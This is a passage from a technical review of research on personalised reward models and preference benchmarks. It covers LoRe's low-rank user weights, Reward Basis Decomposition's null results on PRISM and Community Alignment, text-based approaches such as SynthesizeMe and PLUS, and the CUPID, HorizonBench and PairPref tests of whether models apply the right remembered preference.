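The preferences of PersonalLLM's synthetic users come from reward models, so it is hard to say what any of them likes. Eldagla and colleagues defined their users' preferences using ten named concepts. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses that were high or low in each concept and took the average difference between the two groups' embeddings as that concept's direction. They then gave each of 60 users, or personas, positive weights on a few concepts and negative weights on a few others.

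Concepts with different names can represent nearly the same preference. An earlier list of eleven concepts behaved like only about three and a half independent ones, and the directions for safety and values were almost identical. Two users with different descriptions could therefore have had effectively the same preferences. The team dropped most of the concepts that measured general quality and added six concerned with style. The resulting twelve still behaved like only about five independent concepts, and the team used the ten most independent of them.

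All 60 users judged the same 1,200 responses, 20 for each of 60 prompts. If each user had their own set of responses, one shared function could score well by recognising which responses were written to please somebody, without learning what each user prefers. The team also held out whole prompts for testing, so that a model could not score well by memorising which texts usually win.

The users supplied 14,400 preference pairs, and on 37% of the distinct pairs at least one user preferred A and another preferred B. This figure probably understates the disagreement, because a pair judged by only one user can't show any. Each prompt's 20 responses form 190 possible pairs, which makes 11,400 across the 60 prompts. If the judgments were spread evenly, the average pair received little more than one.

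In a linear model like LoRe, a user's basis and weights combine into one list of 4,096 numbers, which multiplies the embedding to give the reward. Eldagla and colleagues call this list the user's direction. On one split of the data, held-out accuracy was:

| Direction used to predict a user's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 48% |
| One direction fitted to everyone | 52% |
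| Direction fitted to that user | 91% |
| The user's true direction | 100% |

The shared direction did little better than chance, so serving these users requires personalisation. Using another user's fitted direction instead of the user's own lowered the score by 33 points on this split and by 40 on average across four splits.

The true directions in the last row give perfect accuracy, so LoRe's failure on these synthetic users is caused by its ban on negative weights. On human data, LoRe's chance-level 51% with a single function could also have meant that people had no stable tastes.

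In a separate test, Eldagla and colleagues compared each fitted direction with the true directions of all the users. For about half the users, the fitted direction was closer to someone else's true direction than to their own, even though the method predicted choices well. A model can therefore predict most of a user's choices while being wrong about what sets that user apart, and it could easily miss a reversal.

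### A preference planted in real embeddings

Synthetic responses may be easier to tell apart than real ones, so Eldagla and colleagues also planted a preference in the embeddings of real responses from PRISM. They wanted to know whether their method would find personal preferences there, if they existed, from only about 15 pairs per user.

They took the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. They then picked a target direction, either at random or from a named concept such as confidence, and replaced the part of the difference along that direction with an artificial signal. A half-length signal, for example, was half as long as the median difference between real responses. The signal pointed one way for one group of users and the opposite way for another, so the two groups had opposite preferences.

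With no signal, test accuracy for a random direction was 54%. With a half-length signal, it rose to 83%, and the method assigned 99% of users to the correct group. Accuracy stayed at 83% when the signal was eight times as strong, so the remaining errors were not due to a weak signal.

This rules out the simplest explanation for the failure to find personal tastes in PRISM, that 15 pairs are never enough. But the planted taste was probably much stronger than a natural one. If real differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the typical amount along any one direction would be 1/64 of their length, and the half-length signal would be 32 times that. Real embeddings are less even, so the true ratio could be quite different. The test also compared only no signal with a half-length one, so it can't show how weak a taste the method could detect. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they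 could have missed weaker preferences or ones encoded differently.

### Whether any of these users reverse

Eldagla and colleagues' synthetic users and the two groups planted in PRISM each keep the same tastes under every prompt, so neither experiment includes anyone like Ana.

PersonalLLM is less clear-cut because, although its users also have constant weights, its ten reward models take the prompt as input. If one of them scores long answers higher for factual questions and lower for personal ones, a user with all their weight on that model behaves like Ana. About 100 of every 1,000 of LoRe's very diverse users would behave this way.

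Zollo and colleagues don't report whether this happens. They fit a separate regression for each user to see how length and other features affected which responses won, but they pooled all the prompts, which would hide a reversal like Ana's. They also compared prompts containing words such as "imagine" or "poem" with prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where", but they measured how much the population disagreed about each kind, not how any one user's taste changed.

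Pooled results from other work have the same limitation. *PIKA* (2025) analysed 5,000 prompts with five responses each and found that a reward model chose the longest response 30.8% of the time, compared with about 20% if length had no effect. The model might have scored longer responses slightly higher on every prompt, or much higher on some prompts and lower on others.

Anyone could check PersonalLLM's reward models, because the published data include every score. It would take three steps:

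1. Sort the prompts into factual and personal ones, leaving out the doubtful cases.
2. For each reward model, measure how its scores change with length among the eight responses to the same prompt.
3. Compare the average slope for factual prompts with the average for personal prompts.

A change of sign would suggest a reversal, although longer responses may differ in other ways too. The benchmark is also poorly suited to this question because Zollo and colleagues tried to keep the responses similar in length. If all ten models reversed in the same way, personal weights would not be needed to capture the reversal.

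LoRe's high average accuracy doesn't show whether it works for users whose preferences reverse. Suppose one user in ten has such a reversal, and a model predicts half of those users' choices correctly and all of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy would be 95%, and that average wouldn't show which users it served badly.

VRF can also make someone like Ana look as if she has a well-established taste for medium length. It represents each choice as a bell curve over possible tastes and multiplies the curves together. Suppose the curve for choosing a long answer is centred at +1, the curve for choosing a short one is centred at −1, and each has a variance of 1. The combined curve is then centred at 0 with a variance of ½. Two choices that agree would give the same variance, so the estimate is just as certain when her choices conflict. VRF could avoid this if its network encoded her choices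 as "long for a factual question" and "short for a personal one". *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* leaves request-dependent personalisation for future work.

### The missing test

A proper test would plant reversals in the users and check whether a model follows them on new prompts. It could start with 400 synthetic users, 100 with each of the four patterns of taste that Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee represent. For user u in setting s, the reward gap between a long and a short answer would be

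gap = 2 × θ_u(s)

where θ_u(s) is +1 or −1. Ana's values are +1 for factual questions and −1 for personal ones. Training choices would follow the Bradley–Terry model, so about 12% of them would go against the user's true taste. Test scores should use the true taste, which makes a perfect score possible.

The synthetic users need to cover all four patterns, because a shared prompt-conditioned model could serve a population made up only of people like Ana without personal weights. That population is still a useful control, since a model that fails even there can't be using the prompt to identify the setting.

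Some pairs of responses should appear under two prompts, because an answer's topic can otherwise reveal the setting. For example, a long and a short explanation of why siblings fall out would suit both "What does research say about why siblings stop speaking?" and "My sister has stopped speaking to me. Why might that be?"

*RMGAP* (2026) offers a precedent. It takes four responses in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each. In one example, it pairs a terse, formal definition of armed robbery with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model from the family that supplied the embeddings for LoRe and for Eldagla and colleagues averaged 64.7% on the benchmark, so models of this kind seem far from reliable at matching style to prompt. But RMGAP has no users, and its prompts make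 the desired style explicit, whereas the missing test would need prompts that reveal only the setting.

The test prompts should cover topics absent from training. If the training prompts were about salt and sisters, for example, the test prompts could be about volcanoes and a quarrel with a boss. Each test item would again pair a factual prompt with a personal one and count as correct only if the order is right under both, so guessing would score 25%. Reporting the four groups separately would stop good results for Ben and Cho from hiding bad ones for Ana and Dee.

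On the pairs that appear under both kinds of prompt, the arguments about fixed and prompt-dependent weights predict quite different results:

| Model | Groups it can serve | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Response-only functions, fixed user weights | Ben and Cho | Success with Ana would mean that the prompt had leaked into the input |
| Response-only functions, router that reads only the prompt | One of the four | Success with more would mean that the user's identity had leaked |
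| Prompt-conditioned functions, fixed user weights | All four | Failure would point to the embedding, the size of the basis or the fit |
| Response-only functions, router that reads the prompt and the user | All four | Failure would point to the router's training or too few choices per setting |

The comparison is fair only if every model has the same embeddings and training choices. The prompt-conditioned row should include results for both a linear layer and a small non-linear network, in case the embedding doesn't capture the interaction between prompt and length.

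If the prompt-conditioned model fails, a researcher can use the known tastes to find out why. The first step could be to freeze the basis and refit the user weights on thousands of extra choices, which are easy to generate with synthetic users. If accuracy recovers, the original data were too scarce to estimate the weights. If it doesn't, the basis is missing something, and the next step is to add the missing interaction by hand, adapting the planting experiment on PRISM. For every pair, the researcher would add a signal to the difference between the long and short answers' embeddings, pointing one way under factual prompts and the opposite way under personal ones. Gradually strengthening a very weak signal would show how clearly an embedding has to represent "long answer to a personal question" before fixed weights can use it.

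These experiments would be inexpensive. Eldagla and colleagues report that all their GPU work cost less than $15, and that fitting their model to 200 users took about three minutes on a CPU.

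## Evidence from real annotators

Synthetic users have whatever preferences the researcher specifies, so results from them don't show whether a fixed set of weights can capture real people's preferences. Researchers working on LoRe and its successors have studied that question mainly with three datasets of human choices.

| Data set | Who judged | Choices per person | Range of situations |
|---|---|---|---|
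| Reddit TL;DR | 40 workers, after filtering | About 4,000 | One task, judging summaries of Reddit posts |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | 4 to 22, depending on how researchers count | Up to six conversations, on three themes |
| Community Alignment | 15,000 people in five countries | A median of 225 among 200 people analysed | Conversations not sorted by setting |

In Reddit TL;DR, workers compared pairs of summaries of the same post. Bose and colleagues kept only workers with at least 50 judgments. A set of 4,000 comparisons is more than most people will ever give a chatbot, but all the comparisons here concern one task, summarisation. A worker might prefer long summaries of some posts and short summaries of others, and nobody would notice without sorting the posts by subject.

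PRISM covers more situations but has far fewer choices. Its participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated competing responses from 1 to 100. They also filled in a survey about what they wanted from an assistant. Some conversations were unguided, some were about values and some were about a controversial subject. These three themes are the closest the data come to settings, but two of them invite opinions, and none corresponds to Ana's questions about her sister.

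Researchers report different numbers of choices per PRISM participant because they build pairs differently. Bose and colleagues trained on fewer than four examples per user, and Eldagla and colleagues had about 15. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, paired every response in a turn with every other and got a median of 22. Four responses to one message yield six pairs, but all six come from one person's ratings of four texts on one topic, and each person still covers only five or six topics.

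The Community Alignment dataset has many participants and many choices from each. Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 English-language participants who each had at least 50 usable pairs. They did not divide the conversations by setting.

### LoRe's published accuracies

The April 2025 version of LoRe reports these held-out accuracies, in per cent, averaged over users who took part in training and new users:

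| | TL;DR, 100 examples per seen user | TL;DR, 150 examples per seen user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 56.8 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| One shared model, retrained | 60.0 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| PAL | 64.5 | 64.1 | 64.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 66.5 | 71.0 |

On TL;DR, LoRe's lead over the shared model fell from 5.6 points to 2.8 when the training data grew by 50%. The shared model improved by 3.7 points and LoRe by 0.9. Some of the earlier lead may therefore have come from how well the two models learned from scarce data, rather than from differences in the workers' tastes. Bose and colleagues could have trained on about 2,000 pairs per worker, which would have shown whether the lead persists.

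The PRISM result is much stranger, because an average of fewer than four choices per new user apparently raised accuracy by ten points. LoRe scored 71.0% for the 643 new users, compared with 61.0% for the shared model and 59.0% for PAL.

### What the formatting fault affects

Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting fault in LoRe's released code, which is one reason to doubt that gain. Stray punctuation revealed which response was preferred, so all of LoRe's basis functions converged on the direction that marked it. After the correction, the functions no longer converged, and accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

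Eldagla and colleagues do not name the data set behind these two figures, but other details in their paper suggest it is PRISM. They had to compute PRISM's embeddings twice because of the defect. The corrected accuracy also matches the 59.0% that the original reward model scores on PRISM, but that model scores about 64% on Community Alignment. The published LoRe experiments did not include Community Alignment, and Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun TL;DR.

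The fault's effect on the published 71.0% is less clear. As with the PersonalLLM results, a complete leak should also have raised the retrained shared model's score, but the published baselines appear unaffected. The original reward model scored 58.0% in LoRe's table and 59.0% on the corrected data, while the shared models scored 62.5% and 63.3%. The fault in the released code therefore can't fully explain the published table, unless the published experiments used a different version of the code.

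Even so, according to private correspondence cited by Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's higher published accuracies were due to the preprocessing. Outsiders can't check which runs the LoRe team meant. No conclusion should rest on the PRISM figure, and the smaller TL;DR gain still needs independent replication.

Eldagla and colleagues also corrected an error in LoRe's code for an optional penalty that keeps the basis close to the original reward model's scoring direction. The code loaded the model without its trained scoring layer and used a column of an unrelated internal matrix instead. The team replaced this column with the real scoring direction, then ran LoRe with the penalty switched off, which matches the published method and was the setting that favoured LoRe most.

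### Removing the personal terms

Eldagla and colleagues designed their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to measure what personal weights contribute. It splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is specific to user u. After training, the researchers set every δ_u to zero and test the model again. Any loss of accuracy is the contribution of the personal terms.

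On Community Alignment, removing them changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, less than the 0.19-point variation between runs. The model scored about 67%, three points more than the original reward model, but the shared part accounted for the whole gain. LoRe, trained on the same pairs, ordered 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of the test pairs, so it had largely memorised the training choices.

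The penalty on δ_u might have suppressed real differences between people, so the team varied its strength and then removed it. Neither change helped. Restricting the analysis to the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or to the 37 with at least 250, didn't help either. For new people, weights fitted from 5 to 50 pairs never did better than the shared weights.

Two other results suggest that the fitted personal differences contain almost no information. Predicting someone's choices with another person's fitted direction lowered accuracy by about 40 points on the synthetic users, but by almost nothing on PRISM and Community Alignment. And when the model had only one basis function, anyone whose tastes ran opposite to the majority's should have received a negative weight, but only 13 of 1,000 fits (200 people, five runs each) produced one.

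The null result rules out a sizeable average benefit from this method, but a few people with distinctive tastes could still have benefited. If four of the 200 participants each gained 20 points from personal weights, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.4 points, which is close to the sampling error on the roughly 9,000 test pairs.

PRISM also showed no reliable benefit, though it is a weaker test because it has about 15 pairs per person. The team had recovered a strong planted preference from that many pairs, so the small amount of data may not fully explain the result.

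### Giving the model a user's past choices as text

Reward Basis Decomposition describes each person with a few numbers, which it applies to a frozen embedding. Other systems take the person's past choices, or a description based on them, as text, so they can use details that the embedding may have lost.

Ryan and colleagues' system, SynthesizeMe, builds such a description in three steps:

1. A language model looks at some of the person's past pairs, reasons about which response they would prefer, and makes a prediction. The system discards reasoning that led to a wrong prediction and keeps the set that best predicts a few of the person's other choices.
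2. The language model turns this reasoning into a short persona.
3. Using the persona, the system selects the past choices that work best as examples.

The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of a language-model judge or the input of a trained reward model.

The team tested this on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and about 720 PRISM participants. They kept only people with at least five pairs, requests that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. This selection should make individual taste easier to find than it would be in ordinary use. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the accuracies in per cent were:

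| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no information about the user | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Judge with persona | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Judge with past choices | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Judge with persona and past choices | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no information about the user | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned reward model with persona | 72.2 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned reward model with persona and past choices | 72.2 | 63.4 |

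Past choices helped the judge, raising its score on PRISM by 3.4 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 1.2 points on each score. The persona alone did not help.

Even with no information about the user, the fine-tuned reward model did better than every judge. Adding a persona raised its accuracy on PRISM by half a point, which was within the 1.7-point margin of error. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the persona lowered PRISM accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1%. Once a model had learned what people generally preferred in these conversations, information about the individual did not measurably improve its accuracy. Ryan and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend their system mainly for judges that have not been fine-tuned.

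The 8-billion-parameter version of P-GenRM scored 65.3% on PRISM before it averaged many sets of criteria. The unpersonalised model of the same size had scored 64.3% on what appears to be the same benchmark, so P-GenRM's lead over no personalisation was about one point without averaging and about four points with it.

The personas contain a little information about individuals. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two on what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged that a participant's persona strongly matched that participant's own statement 56% of the time, and a randomly chosen person's statement 46% to 47% of the time. Most of what the personas describe is evidently common to many users.

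These tests do not separate new topics from familiar ones. Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice, up to 15. They ran this test on Chatbot Arena because a PRISM participant's choices probably include several on the same topic, whereas a Chatbot Arena user's 15 choices may all be on different topics.

### Predicting the sixth conversation from the first five

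*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) directly tested a system called PLUS on new conversations. PLUS trains a summariser and a reward model together. The summariser writes a summary of the user from past conversations, and the reward model takes that summary as input along with the prompt and response. Reinforcement learning rewards the summariser when its summary raises the probability that the reward model gives the user's actual choice. The reward model then trains on the new summaries, and the cycle repeats.

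Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on data from 1,000 PRISM participants who had completed all six conversations. PLUS summarised five of each person's conversations and used the summary to predict their choices in the sixth. The researchers acknowledge that this test assumes a person's preferences stay the same across topics. That assumption is false for someone like Ana, and a summary of five factual conversations would mislead the reward model about her preferences in a personal one.

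They also tested 308 people who had not taken part in training. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | Held-out conversations of known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared Bradley–Terry model | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Shared model with a distribution of scores | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Reward model given past choices | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Reward model given the user's survey answers | 62.6 | 62.3 |

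On held-out conversations, PLUS was 3.1 points more accurate than the ordinary shared model. But Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional model, which also receives no information about the user, came within 1.1 points of PLUS. If the test contained one choice per person, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 1.5 points, so the 1.1-point difference is weak evidence of personalisation.

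The gain disappeared with new users: PLUS scored 3.2 points lower than the ordinary shared model and 5.6 points lower than the distributional one. Even people's survey answers about what they valued did not help. Nam and colleagues suggest that the shared models succeed by following the majority, and that 1,000 people are too few for PLUS to learn to personalise for such a varied population.

The team had more success when they gave the summaries to GPT-4o and asked it to predict people's choices. They report the results by type of conversation:

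| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with summary | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 65.7 | 77.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Controversy | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| New users | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

With a summary, GPT-4o improved by up to 21 points, but GPT-4.1 improved by only about three on the first two types and not at all on new users. GPT-4.1 did about as well without a summary as GPT-4o did with one. Much of GPT-4o's gain could come from learning what PRISM participants generally like. The published examples of summaries fit this explanation, since they mostly describe people who want detailed, balanced or factual answers. Giving the judge a stranger's summary would test it, as Eldagla and colleagues did with strangers' directions.

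When GPT-4o wrote new answers with the help of the summaries, a reward model rated them above GPT-4o's ordinary answers in 72% of comparisons. This result also needs caution, because the reward model, which used people's survey answers, predicted only about 62% of real choices, and no participant compared the new answers.

PLUS handled a change of topic well in a test with simulated users. After training on users who preferred hearing about either cats or dogs, it scored 94% on users who preferred birds or rabbits, while a reward model given the past choices directly fell from 100% to 73%. Each user kept the same favourite throughout, so the test shows that PLUS can learn an unfamiliar taste, but not whether it can follow one that changes between settings.

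### Test-time training has no human results yet

The method that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026 might improve on these disappointing results. It adjusts the reward model's parameters after each past choice. Swapping the labels in the user's history changed 78% of the method's correct predictions, compared with 14% for models that receive the history as text.

But every user in the tests was simulated. Two of the benchmarks use UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with ratings from AI. Each simulated user in them cares about one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and always prefers the response with the higher rating for it. The third is PersonalLLM. Each user supplied four past choices, and the accuracies with the smaller of two base models were:

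| | Two types of user | Four types of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Past choices as text | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| PLUS | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

The gains over the shared model ranged from 6 to 26 points. They held on prompts unseen in training, but the UltraFeedback tests used the same types of user as training. The largest gain came when the system had to distinguish only two types, and four choices are often enough to do that. Real annotators don't fall into two known types, and these figures don't show how the method would perform on PRISM or Community Alignment.

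The comparison with PLUS also depends heavily on the set-up. Nam and colleagues had reported 69.4% for PLUS on their own two-type benchmark, with a reward model of the same size. Wang and colleagues got 51.8% for PLUS on their version of the benchmark, where the system sees four past choices from a fixed pool.

### Why personal weights might add nothing

The simplest explanation is that the annotators had few stable tastes of their own, at least among the responses they saw. People may largely agree about which answers are better, and choose almost at random when the answers are similar in quality. This would explain why other annotators' directions worked as well as a person's own, and why more data per person didn't help.

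How plausible this is depends on how often people would repeat their choices. Suppose that for every pair, a person has a 70% chance of choosing the response they usually favour. They would give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, and no model could predict more than 70% of their choices, so a shared model that scores 67% could improve by at most 3 points. If the chance were 90%, repeated answers would agree 82% of the time, and the model could improve by up to 23 points. None of the accuracies above was reported with a measure of how often people repeat their choices, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error is predictable.

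Another possibility is that the tastes exist but the model can't represent or estimate them. PRISM has too few choices per person to reveal a subtle taste. Community Alignment has many more, so the embedding is a more likely cause there. The embedding comes from a reward model that other researchers trained to predict general quality, and that training puts little pressure on the model to preserve differences in style on which people disagree. The small gains from text partly fit this explanation, since SynthesizeMe's judge improved when it received past choices. But the fine-tuned reward models also read the full text and gained almost nothing.

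A third hypothesis is that people's preferences reverse between settings. When a model fits one constant direction to all of Ana's choices, they can cancel, which would leave her δ_u close to zero even though she has strong tastes. Data on length are consistent with this. Eldagla and colleagues found that participants preferred the response with more words in just 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment. But the figure would be the same if nobody cared about length, or if half the participants liked long answers and half liked short ones.

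Reversals probably don't explain the whole null result, for two reasons.

The cancellation is complete only when a person's settings balance. Suppose four in five of Ana's requests are factual and her reward gaps are +2 and −2. A constant preference for length would correctly predict 73% of her choices (0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119), and a constant preference for brevity would do equally well for someone with the opposite pattern. A shared model would get about half of each person's choices right, so removing the personal terms would lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, a loss that Eldagla and colleagues did not see.

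This explanation also requires that the embedding not capture the interaction between prompt and length. If it did, constant weights could reproduce Ana's reversal. The explanation is therefore partly a special case of a poor representation.

PRISM could help to decide between the explanations, because it records who made each choice and the theme of each conversation. Nam and colleagues' results by theme don't do this, since they pool everyone's choices within a theme. A researcher could instead estimate each participant's taste for length separately in each conversation, then check whether people who favour long answers in one conversation also favour them in another:

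| Explanation | Two conversations on the same theme | Two conversations on different themes |
|---|---|---|
| Little stable taste | No correlation | No correlation |
| Stable taste that the model misses | Positive correlation | Equally positive correlation |
| Taste that depends on the theme | Positive correlation | Weaker, absent or negative correlation |

Each estimate would be very noisy, but with about 1,000 participants the standard error of a correlation is only about 0.03. A change that everyone shares would not affect the correlations, which suits the purpose because following such a change requires no personal weights. The unguided conversations would first need sorting by subject, since one person may have asked about the sea and another about a sister.

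## Evidence from simulated conversation histories

Researchers can avoid that sorting by having a language model play the user, because they then choose each conversation's topic and what the user wants from it. After several such conversations, they start a new one and test whether a second model can tell which of the user's preferences applies. CUPID, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in 2025, contains 756 conversation histories for this test.

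### A researcher with two co-authors

The researcher mentioned earlier, whose preferred methods depend on the co-author, comes from one of these histories. The researcher wants papers with Dr. Chen to focus on classical methods, because the researcher and Dr. Chen have disagreed in the past, and papers with Dr. Park to embrace the computational methods that Dr. Park has argued for. The researcher names the co-author in the opening request to the chatbot but reveals the preference only by objecting to successive drafts. If the researcher then returns with a new paper written with Dr. Chen, the chatbot should apply what it learned from the earlier sessions about Dr. Chen and disregard those about Dr. Park.

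Every history has eight earlier sessions followed by a new request. There are 252 histories of each type:

- **Consistent:** at least one earlier session has the same context and the same preference as the new request.
- **Contrastive:** the history also includes a session in a different context, where the user wanted the opposite.
- **Changing:** the user once wanted the opposite in the same context, and later sessions show the current preference.

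The contrastive type is the closest to Ana's case, but it is harder for reward factorization. Many people ask both factual and personal questions, so a basis learned from other users can distinguish the two kinds of question. But nobody else's choices depend on whether the co-author is Dr. Chen or Dr. Park. A shared basis might include a function that favours classical methods, but the researcher's fixed weight on it would not change sign with the co-author's name. A model that reads the researcher's own history has the necessary information.

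Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated most of the data. It created 252 characters, each with eight contexts and a preference for every context, and simulated their sessions. A session ended only when the simulated user rated an answer 10 out of 10. Human annotators then checked that the sessions revealed the relevant preferences and that the new request did not reveal them itself. The team revised about 9% of the histories.

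### Scoring a guess about a preference

A model that has read the history first states what it thinks the user wants. GPT-4o splits both this guess and the true preference into short checklists, then gives each item 1 point if the other description fully covers it, half a point if it partly does, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the average over the items in the guess, and recall is the average over the items in the true preference. The F1 score combines them:

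F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the researcher has three requirements for papers with Dr. Chen, and the model guesses four. One guess matches fully, two match partly and one is wrong, so precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 0.5. If the four guesses together fully cover two of the three real requirements and miss the third, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. A model that listed every preference in the history would have high recall, but its low precision would lower its F1.

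In a second task, the model answers the new request, and GPT-4o rates from 1 to 10 how well the answer satisfies the true preference.

### Models often used the wrong session

Kim and colleagues tested ten models. These are the F1 scores, as percentages, for six of them:

| Model | All | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | Relevant sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
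| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 36.2 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 66.5 |
| Mistral (7B) | 28.6 | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |

Adding an opposite preference lowered F1 surprisingly little, from an average of 42.1 on consistent histories to 39.9 on contrastive ones across the ten models. Most of the difficulty was therefore present even when no preferences conflicted. The scores don't show how often a model gave the researcher Dr. Park's methods for Dr. Chen's paper, because opposite and irrelevant guesses both score close to zero.

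Leaving out the irrelevant sessions helped far more. With only the sessions that showed the right preference, F1 rose by 18 to 30 points.

The models could follow a preference well when the instructions stated it outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers then averaged 9.6 out of 10, compared with 8.6 when it was given only the relevant sessions and 7.2 when it was given the full history. For Llama, the averages were 8.8, 7.0 and 4.9.

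Kim and colleagues also read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's guesses that had F1 scores below 20. In 86% of them, the model had taken a preference from the wrong context. Llama did this in 40% of its low-scoring guesses and relied on the request itself or on common sense in another 50%. DeepSeek-R1 made more use of the history but often picked the wrong part of it. These samples came from roughly the worst quarter of the outputs, so wrong contexts may account for a smaller share of milder errors.

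Many chatbots store summaries of past conversations rather than the full text. When Kim and colleagues had each model summarise the sessions first, Mistral's F1 rose by 13 points, while the reasoning models did slightly worse. Most of the gain was in recall. The summaries helped weak models extract preferences from the sessions, but not work out which preference applied.

### Why changed preferences looked easy

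Eight of the ten models scored highest on changing preferences, which Kim and colleagues had expected to be difficult. This is probably because models rely heavily on the most recent sessions. F1 was higher whenever the relevant sessions came near the end of the history. When a preference changes, the relevant sessions usually come near the end, because the current preference has to follow the old one.

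A model with this tendency can therefore score well without detecting that anything has changed. The exceptions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, fit this explanation. They had the highest overall scores and did better on consistent histories than on changing ones, so their success depended less on where the evidence appeared in the history.

Relying on recent sessions helps if Ana's preferences have changed, but not if she is only talking about something else. After three conversations about the sea, a chatbot using this approach would give her four paragraphs about her sister.

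*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) removes much of the advantage of recency. Each of its 360 simulated users has a six-month history of about 163,000 tokens (word fragments). A life event may change a user's preferences, but the conversation that mentions the event doesn't reveal the new ones. For example, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and wants direct frameworks instead. The model chooses among five answers, one of which suits the user's old preference.

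The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. All 25 were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, the opposite of the usual pattern in CUPID. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated answer more often than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Two of the newest models did not improve when shown only the relevant conversations, but their accuracy rose by 11 to 22 points with one added sentence stating the change.

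Some of these mistakes may have been reasonable. Some histories show the new preference in later conversations, but the others mention only an event. Li, Paranjape and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and had them rate their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events came with a large shift in several related preferences, and some of those shifts may have come from careless ratings. If a history mentions a promotion and nothing else, it is therefore fairly reasonable for the model to keep using the old preference.

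The team also selected for hard questions by keeping only those that five models had answered incorrectly without the history. This excludes questions answerable by common sense, but it also means that the right answer is usually one that models don't choose by default. It is therefore less worrying than it seems that ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

### Newer models still overuse what they remember

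All the models in the CUPID experiments date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. *PairPref*, a September 2026 benchmark, tests much newer models on the related task of deciding when to set a remembered preference aside. The two situations in each of its 1,227 pairs share the same request and stored preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them.

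The researchers tested eight models in two ways. In one test, the model picked from four prepared replies. In the other, it wrote its own answer, and a ninth model judged whether the answer relied on the preference and suited the situation. Results for four of the models, in per cent of pairs, were:

| Model | Both right, choosing a reply | Both right, writing an answer | Used the preference both times, writing |
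|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with a prepaid wristband. When the wristband has only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn, Claude Opus 5 correctly picks the prepared reply that recommends it. When it writes its own reply, it tells the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later. The prepared replies may help by presenting the option of setting the preference aside.

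Free writing is also scored more strictly. When the model should set the preference aside, even implicit reliance on it counts as a failure. The researchers also excluded answers that offered a different recommendation for each situation, although such answers could be useful to someone whose situation is unclear. But these rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose only from 17.9% to 26.8% when the instructions explained that a true preference may not apply.

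*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency when models wrote to third parties, where social or institutional norms can make a user's preferences inappropriate. The models that followed preferences most faithfully were also more likely to apply them where they didn't belong. Simply training a model to follow remembered preferences more often could make this worse.

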